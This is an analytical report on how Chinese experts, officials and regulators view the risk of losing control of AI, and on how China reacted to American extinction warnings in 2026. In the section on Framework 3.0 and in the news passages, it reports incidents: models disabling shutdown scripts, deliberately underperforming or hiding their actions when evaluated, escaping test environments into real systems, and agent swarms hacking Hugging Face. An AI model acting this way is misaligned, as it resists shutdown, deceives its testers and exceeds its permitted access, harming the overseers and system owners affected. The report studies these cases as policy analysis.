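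CAICT's interest in extreme risks has varied. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's safety benchmark tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity when it began in April 2024, but that an update a year later covered only hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. In February 2026, CAICT expanded the benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The "medium-low" ranking was based on the danger being distant, so faster progress would be a reason to raise it. By August 2026, several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia AI's (2026) risk monitor, and the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold.

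Company leaders can be more openly impatient. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, told a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 that human-level AI was probably more than ten years away, and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. His estimate may well have changed since. But Chinese experts who doubt the danger are generally harder to name than those who fear it, because nobody organizes joint statements for people who think a risk is remote. For example, the respondents who dismissed the fears in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's 2023 poll on the pause letter were anonymous.

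### What surveys of experts found

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the largest Chinese survey on the subject. The survey ran from May 18 to July 14, 2021, well before ChatGPT. It defined "strong AI" as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every kind of intelligence. Of 1,032 valid responses, 14 percent came from AI scholars and 15 percent from people developing AI technology. The rest came from other scientists, scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and people in other professions, so most respondents were not AI experts.

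68.41 percent of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk, and 77.13 percent thought people should develop it. Unless many skipped one of the questions, at least 45 percent held both views. When respondents described the risks in their own words, their most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Loss of control was therefore a familiar idea to many educated Chinese people years before the international dialogues began.

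The survey also included 63 scholars with honors from four leading Chinese AI and computing organizations, the closest group in the sample to a scientific elite. Among them, 72.13 percent saw an existential risk and 79.03 percent wanted strong AI developed. These percentages imply counts of 44 out of 61 and 49 out of 62, so at least 30 of the 63 held both views. The group is so small that its four-point difference from the full sample on existential risk could easily be due to chance. Across the whole survey, people working in AI were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk.

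The 68 percent is four times the share of students at Tsinghua and Peking University who agreed in 2024 that AI could threaten the human race. Part of the gap arises because Zeng and Sun asked people to assume AI at least as intelligent as humans, which many of the students doubted would ever exist. But most students who did expect superhuman AI didn't call it a threat either. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely could also agree that AI "poses existential risks". And Zeng's team distributed the survey partly through its own WeChat contacts, who had probably heard more about the risk than most people.

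Agreeing was easy in 2021 because the danger seemed far away. Only 3 of the honored scholars expected autonomous AI to reach the human level by 2030, while 13 thought it would match a fruit fly at most. Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese respondents expected strong AI slightly later than foreign experts did. They compare the 89 percent of respondents who chose a date up to and including "after 2120" with a foreign survey that gave 2109 as its 90 percent date. This comparison doesn't work because "after 2120" has no end, so the 89 percent includes anyone who expects strong AI in 2130 or even in 3000.

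International surveys reveal little about whether Chinese researchers fear AI more than others do. AI Impacts, an American research group, runs the best-known one and has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. In the first round, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America, the opposite of what Zeng and Sun suggest. But people can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it. In the third round, half of all respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who expect doom. If other skeptics also declined,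 the surveys overstate concern. Comparisons between countries would be misleading if skeptics in one country were more likely to decline than those in another.

Concordia AI, which released the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026, follows what experts say and write. Its newsletters suggest that concern is spreading to new people more than it is coming to dominate official events. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, one more than in 2024. At the World Internet Conference that November, some 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng and a Cambridge researcher, published a report that proposed halting a model's deployment in an emergency. The official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than political leaders led the discussion of extreme risks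 there.

Concordia AI promotes AI safety as well as reporting on it. It works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Its newsletters are good evidence of what particular experts have said, but they can't show what share of Chinese experts agree.

### How far the group speaks for others

About 25 people from institutions in mainland China signed at least one of the first four dialogue statements, and seven of them had posts at Tsinghua. The organizers chose whom to invite, and anyone who disagreed could stay away. Foreign visitors probably meet a similarly selected group. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe explaining American worries about loss of control on a trip to China and finding a basis for structured dialogue, but Chinese experts who think the subject is nonsense had little reason to meet them.

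However, the signatories include senior people such as the leaders of BAAI, the founder of a major AI company and the head of CAICT's AI institute. Two dozen people can't represent the opinions of China's AI researchers, but they can still influence policy. Wei Kai is now a vice-chair of the AI safety working group at TC260, the national standards committee. The working group's chair, Zhou Bowen, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", as AI Safety in China reports.

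More researchers probably agree with the group that the danger is plausible than support its call for slower development. In the 2023 poll on the pause letter, a little over a quarter of AI researchers, including those who build large models, supported some kind of pause, as Zeng did. Some experts want the government to have the power to stop AI if necessary. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the cabinet, under strict conditions, suspend the development of AI that poses extreme risks. He admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

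The number of visible experts may also understate how many people are worried, because China has few jobs for people who want to work on AI risk. ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle is a lack of money rather than a lack of belief. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly from companies and mostly for established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion in the United States. A 2016 law restricts foreign funding. A graduate in Beijing who fears AI is therefore likely to take an ordinary job, while one in San Francisco could write reports about it at a nonprofit. The visible experts are mostly senior professors and the heads of state-backed institutes, many of which also build AI.

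Political caution affects what these people say. China Media Project argues that the Party's aim of using AI to strengthen the nation seriously constrains individual scientists. A professor at a state university can safely ask for AI to stay under human control, because official documents have included that principle since 2021. That year an expert committee chaired by Xue wrote it into a set of ethical norms, though Carnegie Endowment (2024) cautions that these were nonbinding and came from a single ministry. Demanding that Chinese companies stop training stronger models would be riskier, so the experts' silence on that subject is poor evidence of what they think.

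### Contacts abroad and attitudes at home

Most of the honored scholars in the 2021 survey saw strong AI as a threat to human existence, though they were as keen on developing it as everyone else. They seem to share the public's acceptance of technology but disagree about how large the possible harm is. This is evidence against the idea that a culture used to rapid change makes people calm about AI, since it should have calmed these scientists too. Yao is a poor test of that idea because he grew up in Taiwan and worked in the United States until he joined Tsinghua in 2004.

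Contacts abroad explain much of what the group has done. Its statements came out of meetings with Western scientists, and the model for CnAISDA came from Britain and the United States. Tsinghua, where many of the group's members work, began with American educational support and has unusually close links with foreign universities. Fu's center there, CISS, held four discussions of AI risks with European experts in 2024 and 2025. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2026) summarizes them. Experts with these contacts are also the ones foreigners are most likely to hear about, so the connection between foreign ties and concern about AI risk probably looks stronger than it is.

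Knowing foreign research doesn't determine what an expert concludes. CAICT's report drew on Stanford's AI Index and on German work about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, but still ranked loss of control below data leaks. The 2021 survey found worry about uncontrollable AI before CnAISDA and the dialogues began, although Chinese respondents could have picked it up from foreign books and films. Contacts abroad seem to have supported worried Chinese scientists more than they created the worry, by giving them colleagues, a platform and a reason for their government to listen.

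Zheng Nanning, former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, signed none of the first four dialogue statements and had not spoken publicly about extreme risks from AI before the World AI Conference in July 2025. There he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. He gave the subject one slide in a talk about where AI technology was heading. Three months earlier, he had briefed the Politburo on AI.

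## What China's leaders say about losing control of AI, and what they regulate

Zheng gave that briefing on April 25, 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. An expert lectures at these sessions, and Xi Jinping then tells the officials what he wants done. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

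The summary doesn't mention loss of control. Xi raised it in public fifteen months later, in a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. By then Chinese officials had been using similar language for several years, but nearly all the country's binding rules on AI dealt with other harms.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan covers research, industry and talent, but it also predicts that AI will disrupt employment, privacy, law and ethics, with consequences for economic security and social stability. It calls for officials to develop AI vigorously while keeping it "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase Xi repeated to the Politburo in 2025.

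Like *anquan*, *kekong* (可控, "controllable") has several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists discussing the Shanghai speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, points out that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chip whose supply Washington can't cut off is controllable in the last sense. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the State Council was worrying in 2017 about machines escaping human control.

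In 2023 Chinese officials used less ambiguous language in diplomacy. That July China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to press "the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI quotes him. In October Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, test AI according to its level of risk and keep it under human control at all times. It also opposes countries using technological monopolies to cut others off from AI, a complaint aimed at the United States.

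The Party's Central Committee brought the subject into domestic policy at its Third Plenum in July 2024, when it promised a system for supervising AI safety. The promise is one clause in a long decision on reform. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while another passage lists AI among the strategic industries the state will promote. The clause does not single out catastrophic risks, and the Party seems to have seen AI as one more hazard for the authorities to manage.

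In Shanghai, Xi made four points, which China Daily published in English as *Full text* (2026). In the first, on growth, he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and share open-source AI. In the second, on risk, he said governments should build the monitoring, warning and emergency systems he had described to the Politburo and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Right after that, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", his usual criticism of American export controls. Near the end he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also compared AI to a horse, as Zhang had, but he called it a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

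Arcesati considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the idea at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. She isn't sure he means the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal carried an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in the age of AI. People could lose that kind of control by deferring to chatbots, even obedient ones.

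### What binds, and whom

The table compares the main Chinese rules, policies and statements on AI.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Harms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Illegal content and public order, also privacy and discrimination |
| Emergency response guide (September 2025) | Nobody; advice for AI service providers | Harmful content, data leaks, cyberattacks |
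| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | Creates no new duties for developers | None in particular |
| Companion chatbot regulation (2026) | Companies running companion services | Harm to users, especially minors |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Sets expectations for developers; a mandatory standard is still in drafting | "Operational loss of control", data poisoning, security flaws |
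| State Council call for tiered testing (June 2026) | Ministries, which have to write the rules | Not specified |
| Internet regulator's list of five risks (September 2026) | Nobody | Both catastrophic risk and public order |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Nobody; guidance for developers, providers and users | Both catastrophic risk and public order |

The rules with clear legal force cover content and vulnerable users. Under the 2023 measures, companies must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing material that incites subversion. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures don't apply to models that aren't offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a model capable of escaping control without violating them.

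TC260, the standards committee, wrote the technical document that companies use for these assessments. It lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to discriminating by age, but not loss of control. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The document has no such numerical test for whether a model resists being shut down.

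These content rules can delay products. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the measures, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Beijing could use the same procedure to hold back a model with dangerous abilities if it added a test for them.

The regulation on companion chatbots deals mainly with harm to users and, to a lesser extent, public order, but not with catastrophe. It bans AI partners for minors, so officials were evidently willing to forbid a popular use of AI outright when they could identify who would be harmed. AI Safety in China concludes that they otherwise encourage companion services that meet the requirements. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours, and to have a human take over when someone talked of suicide.

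Other texts have higher legal status but less effect. In October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law and promised, in a new article on AI, to support research, improve ethics guidelines and monitor risks more closely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new obligations for developers in the article.

### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on September 14, covers catastrophic risk more extensively than any other text in the table. The committee wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and has produced three versions in three years to implement Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

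Each version treats the danger as less hypothetical than the last. The 2024 version says it cannot rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The 2026 preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

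The text now also includes a box on incidents. It describes models that kept working after an order to shut down, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script, and others that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. It also describes models that broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems to improve their scores. Western researchers cite these behaviors when they warn about loss of control, and TC260 adds that such behavior could make safety tests unreliable.

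On the same pages, TC260 in a single sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority", promises equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, and calls for the study of common international norms for catastrophic risks. The framework lists other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It thus treats an American export ban as a problem of *anquan*, as it does an AI that deceives its testers. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, found that the rest of the framework covers threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", loss of cultural diversity and AI's effect on carbon targets. An annex on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

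The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies would win users' trust by following it. Companies in China also have reason to take official advice seriously. But regulators need tests to measure how well companies follow the framework, and not all the tests are in place yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical center, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safety guardrails.

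Much will also depend on how officials grade the risks. TC260 proposes grading them by factors that include where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Suppose a regulator scored each of these three from 1 to 5 and added the scores. A mediocre model used in thousands of hospitals might get 2 for intelligence and 5 for each of the others, for a total of 12. An unreleased model that could break into power grids might get 5 for intelligence and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 7. If the regulator used only the highest score, both models would rate 5. Adding the scores works reasonably well for faulty products, but it would underrate a model that becomes dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

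### Tiered testing and the AI+ targets

The State Council may be preparing stronger rules. Xinhua reported that a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on June 29, 2026, called for officials to hold the "bottom line" on AI safety, improve the rules on ethics, testing and certification, and build a supervision system based on tiers of risk. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". That would be a large change if the tests covered dangerous abilities as well as content.

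This isn't clear from the published wording. At another meeting on AI on October 16, the State Council again mentioned the bottom line and asked for stronger risk assessment, but said that measures should vary by industry (Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper). That approach suits AI in hospitals or on the roads better than it suits a general-purpose model, because the same model can write advertisements and search for flaws in a bank's software. The published wording from both meetings also covers computing power, research and commercial use at greater length than safety.

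The AI+ plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70 percent of China to be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030, though it does not specify how to calculate these shares. No official text on loss of control has a comparable figure or deadline.

A country could in principle put modest, well-tested AI into nearly every office and still strictly control the most advanced models its laboratories build. Agents make this harder because they count toward the adoption targets, and a provincial official who promotes them to meet a target is also spreading products that worry the internet regulator. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned that an agent with wide access to a computer, such as OpenClaw, could turn from a capable assistant into an undercover accomplice if attackers took it over.

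In May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behavior by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a safety standard for agents that companies would have to follow, unlike Framework 3.0. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first mandatory safety standard for agents.

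### How concern reaches the leadership

Public opinion seems to have had little to do with official concern about losing control of AI. TC260 first described the danger in September 2024, when there was no visible public campaign about it. Five months earlier, the survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking University had found little fear of extinction. The public has probably had more influence on subjects closer to daily life. The October 2026 guidelines on jobs followed years of open anxiety, and worried parents may have helped bring about the ban on AI partners for minors.

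Advisers have much better access. Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo, and on February 11, 2026, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory lectured the State Council at a study session on AI+, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. Zhou argues that safety should improve in step with AI's abilities, which he calls the "45-degree law". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning about extinction risk, met the Shanghai Party secretary, a Politburo member, in July 2025. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts don't specify which risks they discussed.

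Leaders choose who lectures them, so a lecture isn't proof of influence. They may have picked Zheng because they were already interested in the subject, and nobody outside the room knows whether he told them what he told the conference in Shanghai three months later. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs in 2025, described a fierce scholarly debate that apparently had limited influence on policy, and a regulator that preferred annual frameworks to new binding law.

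In April 2025 Xi asked for an emergency response system for AI. TC260 responded within five months with a guide, published on September 22, that sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity and has companies form response teams, hold drills and report serious cases to regulators. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and one example of the most severe level is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI found nothing in the guide about loss of control.

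Incidents explain why the tone sharpened in 2026. Wang Lihong's second warning, in the Chinese text on Guangming Online, is that the risk of "extreme loss of control" has begun to appear. She cited recent cases at several technology giants, whose models had escaped test environments and attacked real systems. Framework 3.0 included the same cases two weeks later. They can't have started the concern, though, because TC260 first warned of it two years earlier, soon after the Bletchley summit and the first international dialogues between scientists. The concern more likely came from foreign ideas that reached officials through advisers and diplomats.

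Leaders also pay attention to a rival's weapon sooner than to a theoretical danger. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, put AI safety back on the agenda between China and the United States in May 2026. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. This is a fear of what Americans might do with AI, or fail to prevent it from doing. It can lead to the same precautions as a fear of losing control, such as better monitoring and stronger defenses, but it also gives China a reason to build an equally powerful model.

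### Belief or strategy

People who think the leadership is serious can point to how consistent and specific its language has become. Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes a driver needs to go fast on a highway (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). A leader could easily give such a speech just to sound responsible abroad. Xi's warning to the Politburo in January 2026 is stronger evidence because it was addressed to officials who would have to act on it. Framework 3.0 is also stronger evidence because it includes technical detail that a show of responsibility wouldn't require, such as an explanation of how a model disables its shutdown script.

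Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers another reason for the change in DigiChina's collection. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the danger comes from them as well. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

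The same facts support a more cynical account, in which China sounds concerned about the risks because it wants to lead global AI governance. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as DW reported, and Xi used the speech to offer developing countries 5,000 training places. A Foreign Ministry spokesman cited Framework 3.0 to foreign journalists one day after its release, as talks between Xi and Donald Trump approached (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

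Safety language can also protect Chinese companies from criticism. The fifth risk on Wang Lihong's list, "technological hegemony", included countries fabricating test reports to smear other countries' models. She didn't identify the reports. If officials come to treat unwelcome foreign test results as smears, they will lose one of the few independent checks on Chinese AI while their own testing has gaps.

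The strongest evidence for the cynical account is that Beijing hasn't required companies to adopt safety policies for their most advanced models or to test them for dangerous abilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Chinese government already had the tools to require such policies. None of the leading companies had published one. The government delayed chatbots over their content in 2023 and could have delayed them over dangerous abilities too, although Chinese models were weaker then and there was less reason to. The argument will grow stronger with every powerful model that Beijing lets companies release without testing for those abilities.

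Beijing's own export controls could reflect worry about misuse of AI or about losing a technological lead. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, and required exporters to register them in the meantime. A spokesperson said that in the wrong hands they could endanger national security and humanity's common security. But three months earlier Xi had criticized others for stretching national security too far, and the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. If the government were mainly worried about misuse, it would have most reason to fear the models that anyone can already download, though it can no longer recall them. The list is closer to what a government would write to protect its technological lead. Arcesati had raised the same doubt in July, when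 the controls were only a rumor.

China's leaders can believe what they say about AI risk and also say it for strategic reasons, just as American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war and also used arms control for propaganda. The evidence best fits the view that China's leaders find loss of control plausible, have begun to write rules about it, and rank it below economic growth and public order. In the terms used for Lin, the accountant in Chengdu, that is the first part of receptiveness and some of the second. There is no sign of the third, since none of these texts calls for Chinese laboratories to develop their models more slowly.

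Open-source models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Xi promised in Shanghai to keep encouraging them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China nevertheless expects stricter testing before release. If Beijing stopped a company from publishing its best model because the model had resisted a shutdown or could help people make biological weapons, that would be better evidence of concern about safety than another speech, because Beijing would be giving up money and prestige. Blocking the model for discussing Tiananmen would not be such evidence, since it would only continue the political censorship of AI that began in 2023.

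## How American extinction warnings were received in September 2026

Xi Jinping called in Shanghai for measures to "forestall loss of control". Less than two months later, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, warned that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity. When the company's chief executive then called for a slowdown, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering". That complaint needs explaining, because Chinese officials had been describing much the same danger.

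*US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) collects some of the first reports. On September 8 the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The same day Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because "neither company is acting responsibly". Many in the industry had been uneasy since July, when OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

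### A slowdown tied to a lead over China

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now helps build its own successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is that in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

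He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably.

Amodei's plan addresses China well before its third step. Qian quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", and should keep that lead "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized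 distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model.

A hypothetical example shows how this looks from Beijing. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and agree to do only six months' worth of work over the next year. If Chinese companies do a full year's worth, the American lead shrinks to three months. If export controls also halve the Chinese companies' pace, the lead stays at nine months, and China has slowed as much as the United States without having agreed to.

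Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could relax, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating how fast AI is developed.

That week's news made the plan look worse. In a column on September 9, Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, listed what American officials had said and done on September 8, the day the researchers' warnings came out. Three security agencies had accused six leading Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. The treasury secretary had said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI, and the CIA's deputy director had described private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets for spying. Days earlier, a Washington think tank had published a report discussing military strikes on Chinese data centers as a way to stop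 China from building human-level AI first. Its lead author acknowledged that strikes could lead to escalation, but Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism".

### "Fearmongering" and a Cold War playbook

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's essay on September 14. He said that all sides should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

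Foreign commentators took Guo's remark as a rejection of the extinction warnings, but Guo may have been objecting to another claim in Amodei's essay, which also warns that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world. A Chinese diplomat would naturally call that fearmongering. Guo didn't deny that people could lose control of AI. The same day, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which describes models disabling their own shutdown scripts.

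State media treated the danger and the remedy very differently. On September 10, before Amodei's essay, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on the Anthropic researchers, headlined "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'" in Cowhig's translation. The report relayed their fears without ridicule and added that they did not consider the threat imminent.

Three days later, a Global Times commentary called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and objected to the restrictions it proposed on chips, distillation and access to models. But it also described loss of control as a real problem facing all of humanity, and argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. The change of tone suggests that the newspaper objected more to the proposed restrictions than to the warning. Some of the change could also reflect the difference between a news report and an opinion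 piece, which is usually angrier.

### The state security minister's six dangers

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, may well have written his essay before the American warnings, though many foreign reports treated it as part of China's reaction. The magazine China Cyberspace posted it online on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay. But etnet notes that Chen's essay also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, and its latest statistics are from June. If he did write it before the warnings, it shows what he was already worried about.

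He lists six dangers, which the financial site JRJ reproduces at length. The first is the threat to political security from "hostile forces" who use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and stir up conflict. The second is cyberattacks, which he says Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber have made much cheaper and easier. The third is leaks of secrets through foreign spying, Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign chatbots, or flawed agents such as OpenClaw. The fourth is technological monopoly through export controls and closed models. The fifth is disruption of social governance by opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last is AI's growing role in war, and he cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as an example.

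Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). In nearly all of his examples, people use AI to harm other people. Automated decisions come closest to a loss of control, but he treats them as a problem of law and responsibility.

Chen runs an agency that hunts spies and protects the Party, so his list partly reflects his job. Two weeks earlier, the internet regulator had included "extreme loss of control" in its own list of AI risks. So although his essay probably shows the security ministry's priorities, it is poor evidence that the leadership doubts the danger.

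Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wants better monitoring of risks, regular safety guidance and stronger laws, along with more research on chips and other core technologies. His proposed remedies don't include slower development. He also counts export controls, a large part of Amodei's remedy, among the dangers of AI that China needs protection from.

### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, responded to the warnings with an essay about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. He posted it on WeChat on September 13 or 14 (accounts differ). Irene Zhang translates much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

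Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make an AI chip's calculations run fast. He thinks AI will write them as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working because other companies would end his career even if he slowed down or sabotaged his own models. He writes that "when everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves," he has no choice but to join the arms race.

He expects AI to lead to one of two extremes. The first is communism, with much higher living standards for all, though he stops describing it because he worries that the censors won't allow it. The second resembles the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few technology companies control most resources. Only a tiny minority would have the best AI, and everyone else would have weak versions. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He writes that, "to put it dramatically",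 Anthropic controlling it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu expects very powerful AI, but he worries most about who will own it. He and Amodei both think that if only their own side slowed down, competitors would overtake it, but they disagree about which competitor would be a disaster. Liu proposes publishing powerful models so that anyone can use them. This would reduce the power of a few companies, but it would not help prevent a model from escaping control.

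The South Korean news site iNews24 reports that the post got more than 100,000 views in two days. Zhang found that the comments on WeChat, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive. Some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Liu added on September 15 that the views were his own and that his aim had not been to attack Anthropic.

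Zhang concludes that Chinese technologists, who know their American colleagues better than almost anyone else in China does, are starting to think that Americans act only out of anti-Chinese ideology. That may be true of many of them, but the comments aren't enough to establish it. People who admire DeepSeek were the most likely to read and praise the post. Even 100,000 views is only about one for every 5,000 users of AI products in China, based on the figure of more than 500 million in Chen's essay. Criticizing an American company is also much safer in China than criticizing a Chinese one, so if Liu had similar doubts about Chinese technology companies, he had good reason not to voice them.

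### How ordinary people reacted

Two foreign news organizations tried to describe how ordinary people in China felt. CNN's September article, which Actualno retells, found the public fairly calm. It names only two ordinary people, and the others it quotes are analysts. The 22-year-old business student in Beijing who trusted the government to manage the risks also said that people should not fear AI. The other, a 51-year-old man from Liaoning, said that everyone he knew thought AI had already entered every part of life. His remark isn't about danger, so the student is the only member of the public in the article who seems unafraid.

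Two interviews would prove little about Chinese public opinion even if both people had dismissed the danger. If 40 percent of Chinese adults were afraid of AI destroying humanity, two chosen at random would still both be unafraid 36 percent of the time. Reporters also talk to people who are easy to reach and willing to give their names, so their interviewees aren't a random sample.

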